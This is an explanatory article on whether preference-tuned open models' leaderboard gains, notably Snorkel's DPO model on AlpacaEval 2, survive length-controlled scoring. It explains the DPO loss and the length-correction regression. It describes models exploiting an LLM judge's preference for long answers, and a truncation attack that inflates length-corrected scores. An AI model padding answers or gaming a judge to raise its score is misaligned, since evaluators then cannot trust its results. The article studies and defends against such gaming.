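# Do the gains of preference-tuned open models survive length correction?

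## What is the dispute, and what do you need to know to follow it?

Preference optimisation is a late stage of language model training. Developers take pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and train the model to favour the preferred kind. From 2023 on, developers of open models (models whose weights anyone can download) did this largely with direct preference optimisation, or DPO. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that nine of the top ten models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, hosted by the model-sharing site Hugging Face, had been trained using DPO.

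The tuned models also rose quickly on leaderboards where a second language model, the LLM judge, assesses the answers. These judges tend to favor long answers, and the tuned models often wrote long ones. The dispute is over how much of the rise came from better answers and how much from length exploitation, which means raising a score by writing longer answers that are no better.

### How DPO trains on preferences

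DPO needs a starting model that can already follow instructions, usually one fine-tuned on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) or a finished "instruct" model that has been released. It also needs preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. In the original recipe, the starting model writes both answers and people choose between them. Later projects often replaced the people with a reward model, a network that scores answers, or with an LLM judge, and any bias toward longer answers in those labels became part of the training data.

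The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a reward model to the pairs and then trains the language model to earn high reward without drifting too far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both steps. They assume, with the standard Bradley–Terry model of choice, that the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between two hidden rewards. They then use a known result: the model that best trades reward against drift gives each answer its old probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned round, that formula expresses the reward $r$ through the model's own probabilities. The rescaling factor is awkward to compute, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is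 subtracted from the other. What remains is a loss that needs no separate reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \sigma\big(\beta\, d(y_w) - \beta\, d(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad d(y) = \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to answer $y$ given prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs.

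The log-ratio $d(y)$ measures how far training has moved the model on one answer. It is zero if the answer is as likely as before, about 0.69 if it is twice as likely, and negative if it is less likely. Rafailov and colleagues call $\beta d(y)$ the implicit reward. At the first step the two models are identical, so every implicit reward is zero. Training then pushes the implicit reward of the preferred answer above that of the rejected one, most strongly for pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order.

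The parameter $\beta$ controls how strongly training discourages the model from drifting from its starting point. For the loss to assign the preferred answer a 73% probability of winning, the two implicit rewards must differ by 1. That requires a gap of 2 between the log-ratios when $\beta = 0.5$, but a gap of 20 when $\beta = 0.05$, so a small $\beta$ lets the model drift much further. In the experiments of Park and colleagues, models with a smaller $\beta$ also wrote longer answers on average.

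Many variants followed. The one that matters most here is SimPO. It drops the reference model, divides an answer's log-probability by its length, and requires a minimum margin between the two answers (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*).

### How a judge's choices become a score

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. One model's two-sentence answer is to blot the stain, cover it with salt, rinse with cold water after ten minutes, and then wash as usual. Another model's answer gives the same advice as a numbered list under a heading, explains why salt works, warns against hot water, and ends by offering more help. The second answer is perhaps eight times as long. Some of the extra text is useful, such as the warning about hot water, and some is padding.

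On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 prompts, each answer from the tested model is compared with one from a fixed baseline model, a version of GPT-4 Turbo. The judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, receives both answers in random order. Its instructions, which *SP^2DPO* (2026), a paper on a DPO variant, reprints, are to rank the answers by what humans would prefer. The judge replies with a single token (a word or piece of a word) that names the winner, and the benchmark records that token's probability. If the long answer comes from the tested model and the short one from the baseline, and the judge gives the long answer a probability of 70%, the tested model scores 0.7 on this prompt. The raw win rate is the average score over all 805 prompts, written as a percentage. The baseline scores 50% against itself by construction.

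The second version of the benchmark went live on 3 January 2024, according to the documentation of *AlpacaEval* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Since 12 March 2024 its leaderboard has defaulted to a length-controlled (LC) win rate, a regression estimate of what the win rate would be if both models' answers had equal length. However, the documentation page for *alpaca eval*, the version of the test in the EvalScope toolkit, lists the LC win rate as unsupported, so a score under the AlpacaEval name may be either the raw or the LC win rate.

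Arena-Hard uses 500 harder prompts, mostly technical. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, drew them from 200,000 queries to Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The judge first writes its own answer to the prompt, then picks one of five verdicts, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". It judges each pair again with the order of the answers swapped, and the two verdicts can differ. A Bradley–Terry model turns the 1,000 verdicts into a strength for each model, and the published score is the expected win rate against the baseline, here GPT-4-0314. A heavy loss lowers the score more than a narrow one. The original version, v0.1, does not correct for length by default. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, later added optional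 style control, which adjusts for length and for formatting such as headers, bold text and lists.

MT-Bench, the oldest of the three, grades each model's replies on their own, without comparing them to another model's. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, wrote 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and had GPT-4 grade every reply out of 10. The long wine answer might get a 9 and the short one an 8, and the reply to a follow-up about a wool jumper would get its own grade. A model's score is the mean of its 160 grades. This score is poor at separating models of similar quality. According to the April 2024 post that introduced Arena-Hard, MT-Bench gave non-overlapping confidence intervals for only 22.6% of pairs drawn from 20 leading models, compared with 83.2% for AlpacaEval 2 with length control and 87.4% for Arena-Hard. A difference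 of a tenth of a point on MT-Bench is therefore weak evidence that one tuning method is better than another.

How strongly these judges favour length depends on what the extra words contain. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and pasted the reworded copy above the original. As judges, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4, the stronger judge, preferred it only 8.7% of the time. Added detail, however, did raise scores from a GPT-4 Turbo judge. When Li and colleagues told GPT-3.5-Turbo to explain things in as much detail as possible on Arena-Hard, its answers grew from 328 to 421 tokens and its score rose from 23.2 to 29.9. When they told it only to be chatty, its answers grew to 361 tokens and its score hardly changed.

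Detailed answers may be more helpful. In the human annotations that accompany *AlpacaEval*, crowd workers chose the longer answer in 64% of the cases where the lengths differed noticeably, compared with 68% for the GPT-4 judge of the benchmark's first version. A preference for length is therefore partly a preference for content, so showing that the winning answers were long doesn't settle the dispute.

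### The suspicion in early 2024

Within weeks of its launch, the AlpacaEval 2 leaderboard had some surprising models near the top. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) described a 70-billion-parameter model trained with one supervised round and two rounds on preferences it had judged itself. Its raw win rate was higher than those of Claude 2 (17.2%), Gemini Pro (16.9%) and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 (15.8%). The company Snorkel AI got a higher win rate still with a much smaller model. It applied DPO to Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using preferences from a reward model called PairRM.

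*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the leaderboard of 19 March 2024, on which Snorkel's entry had a raw win rate of 34.9%. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, had 29.0%, and the entry listed as GPT-4 had 23.6%. Snorkel's answers averaged 2,616 characters, while those of the two proprietary models averaged fewer than 1,400. Unlike the other two, Snorkel's entry was also a "best-of-16" system, which generates sixteen answers to each prompt and submits one.

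Park and colleagues published the suspicion that same month. They wrote that the best open models matched strong proprietary ones on overall win rate but lagged well behind after correcting for length, and they cited others who had already blamed the judge's preference for verbosity. Snorkel AI did not really disagree. It said that both the benchmark and the reward model used in training favoured longer responses, which encouraged the model to produce them, and it asked for the leaderboard to change its method.

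### Three claims under one number

Much of the argument since then has gone wrong because a single win rate can support three different claims. Claim (a) is that tuning improves a model over its starting point. Claim (b) is that one tuning method beats another, SimPO over DPO for instance. Claim (c) is that an open model rivals a proprietary one. They call for different comparisons, and a correction for length can treat them quite differently, as an invented leaderboard shows:

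| Model (invented) | Average length in characters | Raw win rate | LC win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open starting model | 1,500 | 15% | 18% |
| Same model, tuned with method M | 2,600 | 35% | 28% |
| Same model, tuned with method N | 1,900 | 30% | 31% |
| Proprietary model | 1,400 | 32% | 41% |

In the raw column, method M lifts an open model above a proprietary one. With length controlled, the proprietary model leads by 13 points, because its short answers had lost it votes in the raw comparison, so claim (c) no longer holds. Claim (a) still holds, since method M improves on its starting model by 10 points, half the raw gain of 20. Claim (b) is reversed, with N ahead of M. Someone who reads only that "length correction wiped out the lead" could think it refers to any of the three claims.

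Snorkel's model shows a real improvement over its starting model (a) but has a poor case for parity (c). On Li and colleagues' Arena-Hard leaderboard of April 2024, it scored 20.7, against 12.6 for the Mistral model it started from. The confidence intervals do not overlap, and the answers averaged 564 and 541 tokens respectively, so length can hardly explain the gain. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 37.9 with answers averaging only 354 tokens. Snorkel's entry had more than twice GPT-4's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2, but little more than half its score on Arena-Hard. Arena-Hard's harder prompts and the absence of best-of-16 selection may explain part of this reversal, so it does not isolate the effect of length.

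Claim (b) is the most fragile of the three, because competing methods often differ by only a few points and also differ in answer length. In a small example from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained on GPT-4o's preference labels did unexpectedly poorly on AlpacaEval 2 compared with a model trained on a much cruder signal, the size of the model that wrote each answer. The paper's likely explanation is that GPT-4o's labels favoured length. The model trained on them wrote about 200 characters more per answer, and the length correction lowered its score.

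Claim (c) has another weakness that length correction can't fix. The AlpacaEval 2 baseline, listed as gpt4_1106_preview, is a GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) described a 7-billion-parameter model as "GPT-4 Level" in its subtitle, based on an LC win rate of 50.5% with answers almost exactly as long as the baseline's. This means that one judge rated the model about equal to one 2023 model on 805 mostly simple prompts. In the same table, GPT-4o, the newer OpenAI model from May 2024, scored 57.5%. A high win rate on this benchmark doesn't show how a model would compare with those of 2026. The old baseline matters less for (a) and (b), since both models in the comparison are measured against it, and papers such as *SP^2DPO* still use the benchmark, with length control, to compare tuning methods.

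## How does length correction work, and what did it do to the leaderboard?

Length correction happens after judging and doesn't change the answers. Dubois and colleagues fit a regression that predicts the judge's preferences on AlpacaEval 2 partly from the difference in length between the two answers. They then calculate what the regression would predict if that difference were zero.

The idea comes from causal inference. A model can win over the judge directly, by writing a better answer, or indirectly, by writing a longer one that the judge favours for its length. Holding length fixed removes the indirect route. AlpacaEval's designers at first chose not to correct for length because their human annotators also favoured long answers. Dubois and colleagues argue that this reasoning no longer held once the benchmark was used as a leaderboard, since AI systems could then exploit the judge's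 preference in ways that probably would not have worked on people.

### The regression

For a prompt $x$, let $z_m$ be the answer of the tested model $m$ and $z_b$ the answer of the baseline $b$. The regression predicts the probability $q$ that the judge prefers $z_m$:

$$q = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} \;+\; \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\Big(\frac{\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b)}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} \;+\; \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

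The logistic function $\sigma$, familiar from the DPO loss, turns the sum of the three terms into a probability.

The model term is a single number for how much better or worse the tested model is than the baseline after accounting for length and prompt. The length term divides the difference in length by $s$, the standard deviation of such differences, and takes the hyperbolic tangent of the result. That function roughly equals its input near zero and levels off at 1 and −1, so the first few hundred extra characters count for more than the next few hundred. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly the judge's verdicts on the tested model are associated with length. In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ is the prompt's difficulty for the baseline, and $\psi_m - \psi_b$ measures how closely the tested model's results follow that difficulty. This term accounts for variation between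 prompts rather than for length, and so makes the other estimates more precise.

Dubois and colleagues fit the parameters in two stages. They first run a joint regression over every model on the leaderboard, with $\psi_m - \psi_b$ fixed at one, to estimate a difficulty value for each of the 805 prompts. They then keep those values and fit the remaining three parameters for each model separately, using only that model's 805 judgements. Both stages use logistic regression, with cross-validation and a penalty on large weights to guard against overfitting. A leaderboard of 128 models would need 1,189 parameters, estimated from about 103,000 judgements. Because each model has its own fit, adding a new model doesn't change the scores of older ones.

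The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ therefore comes from comparing a model's own answers across prompts. It is positive if the judge prefers the model more often on prompts where its answer is longer than the baseline's, and less often where its answer is short. So two models with the same average length can receive quite different corrections.

To get the LC win rate, one sets the length difference to zero. Since $\tanh(0) = 0$, the length term disappears, and the average over all prompts of what remains is the corrected score:

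$$\text{winrate}^{\text{LC}} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

Suppose a model has a model term of −0.5 and a length coefficient of 0.8, and the instruction term for a prompt is zero. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the scaled difference is 1. The hyperbolic tangent of 1 is about 0.76, so the length term is 0.61 and the sum is 0.11, which the logistic function turns into a raw win probability of about 53%. Removing the length term leaves −0.5, which gives a corrected probability of about 38%, so the model goes from looking slightly better than the baseline to looking clearly worse. If the answer were two standard deviations longer than the baseline's, the raw figure would be 57%, only four points higher, because the hyperbolic tangent has nearly levelled off. If it were one standard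 deviation shorter, the raw figure would be 25%, but the corrected figure would still be 38% in both cases.

The formula keeps two properties of the raw win rate, so people can still read the corrected number as a win rate. A model compared with itself scores 50%, because all three terms are then zero. If the tested model and the baseline swap places, every term changes sign, so a score of 38% becomes 62%. The fitted weights also predict the win rate between any two models on the leaderboard, and Dubois and colleagues used these predictions to recompute the ranking with other models as the baseline.

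### Tests of the corrected score

If the correction works, telling a model to be wordy should no longer raise its score much. Dubois and colleagues tested this by running six models as usual, with an instruction to give as much detail as possible, and with an instruction to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information.

| Model | Raw win rate, lowest to highest | Range in points | LC win rate, lowest to highest | Range in points |
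|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 to 64.3 | 41.4 | 41.9 to 51.6 | 9.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 13.7 to 24.6 | 10.9 | 23.0 to 23.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4 to 23.2 | 13.8 | 21.6 to 33.8 | 12.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 to 24.4 | 15.2 | 18.2 to 30.3 | 12.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | 7.4 to 12.8 | 5.4 | 15.8 to 22.0 | 6.2 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 to 2.9 | 0.9 | 4.5 to 6.8 | 2.3 |

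Changing one sentence in the baseline model's prompt moved its raw win rate across a range of 41 points, but its LC win rate across fewer than 10. Mixtral's corrected score hardly moved. The results for the other models are less impressive. The range for GPT-4 of June 2023 fell only from 14 points to 12 after correction, and the range for GPT-3.5 Turbo grew slightly, from 5.4 points to 6.2. Dubois and colleagues summarise the improvement as a fall in the normalised standard deviation from 25% to 10%, but this relative measure looks better partly because the weaker models' corrected scores are higher to begin with.

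Some of the remaining movement may reflect real changes in quality, since a model told to be brief can leave out something the reader needs. But the movement is still large enough to matter. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), length instructions alone moved one tuned model's LC win rate between 23% and 29%.

The second test compared the ranking with human votes. Across the 38 models that appear on both AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree exactly, was 0.94 for the raw win rate and 0.98 for the LC win rate. A bootstrap test, which repeats the comparison on resampled data, gave a p-value of 0.07, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold. The increase still suggests that the judge had been rewarding length more than people did. The Arena ranking included any effect of length on votes at the time, because LMSYS (2024),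 the group behind the site, didn't add an option to remove it until August. If the judge and the voters had favored length equally, removing its effect from only the judge's scores should have lowered the correlation.

The LC win rate matches human votes less closely among the strongest models. Li and colleagues, who were introducing the rival benchmark Arena-Hard, found a Spearman correlation of 0.908 across 20 top models, marginally below the 0.913 of MT-Bench. They preferred a stricter measure, which uses only pairs of models that the human votes separate with confidence. A benchmark gains one point for each pair it confidently puts in the same order, loses one for each it confidently puts in the opposite order, and gets nothing for pairs it doesn't confidently separate. On that measure the LC win rate reached 81.2%, Arena-Hard 89.1% and MT-Bench 26.1%. The LC win rate evidently sorts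 a broad field of models well. That is some support for using it on claim (c), the comparison of open with proprietary models, but little support for using it on claim (b), where two versions of the same model may differ by two points.

A developer could exploit a correction that compensates for short answers by cutting nearly all of a model's answers to a few characters and leaving intact only those that beat the baseline at about the baseline's length. Losing would then correlate almost perfectly with brevity. An unregularized regression would attribute the losses to length, so the model would look strong once the length term was set to zero. Dubois and colleagues tried this on GPT-4 outputs. The altered outputs had a raw win rate of 3.7% but an LC win rate of 25.9%.

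Their remedy is a mild extra penalty on the length coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$, so the fit attributes poor results to the model term first and uses length only for what is left over. The penalty lowered the attacker's score to 12.2% and had no perceptible effect on honest entries. That score is still more than three times the answers' raw win rate, but anyone who compares the two would notice the gap. According to the *AlpacaEval* documentation, the website still shows the raw win rate next to the corrected one.

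Users of the benchmark had already suggested two simpler corrections, and Dubois and colleagues tested both. The length-balanced win rate splits the prompts into those where the tested model's answer is longer than the baseline's and those where it is shorter, computes a win rate for each group, and averages the two. This metric had a correlation of 0.95 with Chatbot Arena. However, each group counts for half the score, even if it is tiny. If a model writes longer answers than the baseline on 780 prompts, the other 25 determine half its score. The truncation attack exploits this weakness, and it gained 40.8 points under length balancing, compared with 8.5 under the regression.

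The length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a logistic function of the average difference in length. It did surprisingly well: its correlation with human votes was 0.96, and the attacker gained only 3.6 points, less than under the regression. Dubois and colleagues still chose the regression because it varied less when the prompt asked for more or fewer words (10%, compared with 15%), correlated slightly better with human votes, and produces a win rate, which a quotient generally isn't.

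### The reshuffle of March 2024

In its January announcement, Snorkel AI (2024) reported that its open model with 7 billion parameters ranked second on AlpacaEval 2, behind GPT-4 Turbo. This was the strongest version of claim (c). On the leaderboard of 19 March, Snorkel's entry still ranked second by raw win rate, followed directly by two similar entries.

One of these, Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM, came from Contextual AI. It started from the same Mistral model and used Snorkel's preference data, but replaced DPO with KTO, a related training loss that treats preferred and rejected answers separately rather than in pairs. The other, pairrm-Yi-34B-Chat, combined a larger open chat model with PairRM, the reward model Snorkel had also used. The table shows how these three and some other entries fared when Dubois and colleagues applied the correction.

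| Entry | Average length in characters | Raw win rate | LC win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 2,049 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0 | 40.4 | +5 |
| Qwen1.5-72B-Chat (open) | 1,549 | 26.5 | 36.6 | +5 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 1,140 | 15.8 | 30.2 | +20 |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO-best-of-16 (open) | 2,616 | 34.9 | 30.0 | −8 |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM (open) | 2,521 | 33.2 | 29.7 | −8 |
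| pairrm-Yi-34B-Chat (open) | 2,195 | 31.2 | 28.8 | −8 |
| Claude 2 | 1,069 | 17.2 | 28.2 | +9 |
| Guanaco 7B (open) | 1,364 | 2.9 | 2.9 | −7 |

The three entries fell from second, third and fourth place to tenth, eleventh and twelfth. Their outputs had all been longer than the baseline's. By 9 April Snorkel's entry had fallen further, to twelfth. Snorkel AI's *How Snorkel topped the AlpacaEval leaderboard (and why we’re not there anymore)* (2024) attributes the drop mostly to the new scoring and partly to newer models.

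The correction doesn't raise the score of every model that writes short answers. Guanaco 7B, an older and much weaker model in the bottom row, wrote about as much as Claude 3 Opus but gained nothing. This is partly because percentages near zero move less than percentages near the middle, but the same shift in log-odds that took Claude 3 Opus from 29.0% to 40.4% would still have lifted Guanaco from 2.9% to roughly 4.7%. Presumably the judge rarely preferred Guanaco's answers, whether they were long or short, which would have left its length coefficient near zero.

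The result counts against claim (c), but mostly because the proprietary models' scores rose. Snorkel's entry led Claude 3 Opus by 5.9 points in raw win rate and trailed it by 10.4 with length controlled. Of that 16.3-point swing, 11.4 points came from Claude 3 Opus's rise and 4.9 from Snorkel's fall. Against GPT-4 of June 2023, Snorkel's lead of 19.1 points became a deficit of 0.2, and three quarters of the change came from GPT-4's rise. The reversal thus depends heavily on an estimate of how proprietary models would have done with longer answers than they wrote.

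The regression estimated a 30.2% win rate for the usual answers of GPT-4 (June 2023), but no judge has awarded the model that rate. When it was told to give more detail, its raw win rate rose only to 23.2%. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because the detailed answers may still have been shorter than the baseline's.

Arena-Hard provides better support because the two models' answers happened to be of similar length. Without length correction, Claude 3 Opus scored 60.4 and Snorkel's model scored 20.7. Claude's answers averaged 541 tokens, and Snorkel's were slightly longer. Length can't explain a gap of that size, although the harder prompts and the absence of best-of-16 selection may have widened it. Still, neither Arena-Hard nor the corrected AlpacaEval 2 supports the idea that a 7-billion-parameter model had overtaken Claude 3 Opus.

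A weaker version of claim (c) is better supported. With length controlled, Snorkel's entry was level with GPT-4 of June 2023 and a little ahead of Claude 2, which is not a trivial result for a model of its size. The correction also did not penalize models simply for being open. Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, whose weights are public, wrote fairly short answers and gained 10 points, which kept it narrowly ahead of the March 2023 version of GPT-4, at 36.6% to 35.3%. The correction did remove the apparent lead of a few long-winded open systems over the best proprietary models. Dubois and colleagues described this pattern only as "consistent with the hypothesis" that open models had exploited the judge's length bias.

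Small gaps between open and proprietary models also depend on which model is the judge. Dubois and colleagues repeated the evaluation of five models with Claude 3 Opus and with Mistral Large as the judge. The order stayed the same, but the scores changed. GPT-4 of June 2023 scored 30.2% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 20.5% with Claude 3 Opus and 34.3% with Mistral Large. None of the three demoted entries was among the five, so the test doesn't show whether another judge would have kept Snorkel's entry level with GPT-4.

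### What the leaderboard can't tell about DPO

The leaderboard ranks finished systems, some of which score higher partly because they pick the best of several answers, so the change in rankings doesn't isolate the effect of DPO. Snorkel, for example, used PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter model that compares two candidate answers and scores their relative quality. According to LLM-Blender, the project that released PairRM, developers can use such a model to choose among answers at inference and to produce preference data for training, and Snorkel used it for both.

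The Yi entry shows how misleading the grouping can be. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a glossary page that archives part of the leaderboard, lists Yi-34B-Chat on its own with a raw win rate of 29.7% and an LC win rate of 27.2%. With PairRM, it scored 31.2% and 28.8%. PairRM added about one and a half points on either measure, and the plain chat model already had a high raw score that fell under correction, so the Yi entry's eight lost ranks are not evidence about Snorkel's training recipe.

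Testing claim (a), that tuning improves a model over its starting point, requires comparing the tuned model with its starting model. The table of leaderboard changes lacks this comparison, but *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) includes it for Snorkel's model. The paper introduces SPPO, a competing tuning method, and lists Snorkel's model and its starting model as baselines, each with and without best-of-16 selection.

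| System | Average length in characters | Raw win rate | LC win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 (starting model) | 1,676 | 14.72 | 17.11 |
| Starting model with best-of-16 | 1,529 | 17.94 | 22.45 |
| Snorkel's DPO model | 2,736 | 30.22 | 26.39 |
| Snorkel's DPO model with best-of-16 | 2,616 | 34.86 | 29.97 |

DPO alone raised the raw win rate by 15.5 points and the LC win rate by 9.3, so about 60% of the gain remained after length correction. This is a substantial improvement over the starting model, though the eight-rank drop obscures it. Without selection among sixteen responses to each prompt, however, the DPO model's LC win rate is 26.39%, below GPT-4 of June 2023 and Claude 2. The near-parity in the March table therefore depended on that selection.

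Selection made both models' answers slightly shorter, by 120 to 150 characters on average, so extra text does not explain the gains from selection. Those gains also overlap with the gains from DPO. When PairRM selects from sixteen answers for each model, DPO's advantage in LC win rate shrinks from 9.3 points to 7.5, which is 44% of the corresponding raw gain of 16.9 points. PairRM also supplied the preferences for DPO training, so selecting among the starting model's answers probably captures some of the same improvement without any training.

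*S-SPPO* (June 2026) reprints these rows for the starting model and for Snorkel's model without selection, and still reports raw and LC win rates side by side. But the public leaderboard was last updated on 27 December 2024, according to Klu.

*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* also reports a new three-round DPO run on the same Mistral model, scored after each round. The first round raised the LC win rate from 17.11% to 23.81%, while the average answer grew by only 47 characters. The second added about 300 characters and 4 points of raw win rate, but only 0.4 points of LC win rate. After the third, the answers were longer again and both scores had dropped. Most of the gain in LC win rate therefore came before the answers had become noticeably longer. Because the paper promotes a rival method, its DPO training may not have been tuned for the best results, and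 the resulting models did score below Snorkel's own.

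## Why does DPO lengthen answers, and does quality hold when training restrains length?

The LC win rate is an estimate made after training. A more direct check is to change the training so that the model writes shorter answers, and then judge those. If the scores fall back to their pre-tuning level, the gain came mostly from verbosity. Several groups have tried this since 2024. Their methods differ because some look for the cause of the extra length in the arithmetic of the DPO loss and others in the preference pairs.

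### A reward that adds up over tokens

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the log-ratio $d(y)$ in the DPO loss is a sum too, with one term for each of the answer's $|y|$ tokens:

$$d(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

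Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it.

Suppose the preferred answer has 200 tokens and the rejected one 100, and training makes every token in both answers about 2% more likely, a log-ratio of 0.02 per token. The log-ratio is then 4 for the long answer and 2 for the short one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit rewards are 0.4 and 0.2, a margin of 0.2, and the loss on this pair falls from 0.69 to 0.60. The loss falls only because the preferred answer is longer. The model has learned nothing that distinguishes the two answers, since the log-ratio per token is the same for both. If the short answer had been preferred, the same change would have raised the loss to 0.80.

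In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) write the loss out this way and argue that DPO overestimates the reward when the preferred answer is longer and underestimates it when that answer is shorter. The token count also affects the size of each training step, because the gradient contains one term per token. DPO partly limits this effect by giving less weight to pairs that already have a large margin. In the example, however, the margin of 0.2 lowers that weight only from 0.50 to 0.45, while the preferred answer contributes twice as many terms as the rejected one.

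Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They differentiate the loss with respect to the probability of each answer and find that the loss is more sensitive to the less probable answer, which is usually the longer one. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a small probability also changes less for a given change in the model's parameters. The two effects cancel exactly, leaving only the effect of the number of tokens.

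The uniform rise in the example is only an illustration. In practice the log-ratios of preferred and rejected answers often both fall during training. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, explain that this is expected when the reference model has already been fine-tuned on the preferred answers, since moving away from it makes those answers less likely on average. A uniform fall would favour the shorter answer, because −2 is greater than −4. So the summation lets length alter the margin without any difference in content, but whether this pushes the model towards longer or shorter answers depends on the data and on how training proceeds.

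Lu and colleagues have good evidence that this matters in practice. From UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 preference pairs, they drew two subsets of 27,000 pairs, one where the preferred answer was always longer and one where it was always shorter. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model, Tulu2-13B-SFT, with DPO on each subset. The model trained on longer preferred answers averaged 51.0% on five tests with checkable answers. The model trained on shorter ones averaged 40.6%, nine points below the starting model. On IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions such as a word limit, the model trained on shorter answers scored 6%, compared with 37% before training.

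Bad labels alone can't have caused the collapse, though the two subsets contain different pairs and one may have had worse labels. When Lu and colleagues trained again on the pairs with shorter preferred answers, this time counting the same number of tokens from each answer in a pair, the average came back to 49.7%, level with the starting model.

### Length gaps in the preference data

If the preferred answers in a dataset are usually longer, any method that learns from those preferences is pushed towards longer answers. The length gap between preferred and rejected answers depends heavily on which models wrote them. In October 2026, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues measured this gap in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* for six datasets built on the same prompts. For five of them, two models from one family answered every prompt, and the larger model's answer counted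 as preferred, without any judge. For the sixth, several models wrote the answers and an LLM judge ranked them.

| Preferred answer from | Rejected answer from | Preferred answer is longer | Median difference in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-27B | Gemma2-9B | 87.0% | 723 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-0.6B | 81.7% | 510 |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | 81.5% | 524 |
| Several models, ranked by a judge | Several models, ranked by a judge | 55.3% | 64 |
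| OLMo2-7B | OLMo2-1B | 47.7% | 0 |
| OLMo2-32B | OLMo2-1B | 43.8% | −8 |

On the Qwen3 and Gemma2 data, a rule that always picks the longer answer would match more than four fifths of the labels. On the OLMo2 data, it would do slightly worse than chance. The large gaps reflect differences in how two models write, not a judge's preference for longer answers, since no judge was involved.

A dataset without a length gap can still contain other shortcuts. Curci and colleagues trained with a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the answer's length, and the two-model datasets still gave much smaller gains than the judge-ranked one, even where the lengths were balanced. They also fitted a classifier on maths problems for two of the model pairs, including an OLMo2 pair with almost no length gap. The classifier used only formatting, such as bold text and answer markers. Its AUROC, the chance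 of ranking a random preferred answer above a random rejected one, was 83% for one pair and 100% for the other.

### A length penalty inside DPO

DPO can lengthen answers even when the preferred answers in its training data are only slightly longer than the rejected ones. Park and colleagues used DPO to train Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on two older datasets of human preferences. In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, the preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7, a gap of 5%. In Reddit TL;DR, a collection of summaries of forum posts, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2, a gap of 8%. The researchers trained models at three values of $\beta$ and sampled 256 answers from each. These answers were about twice as long as those in the data.

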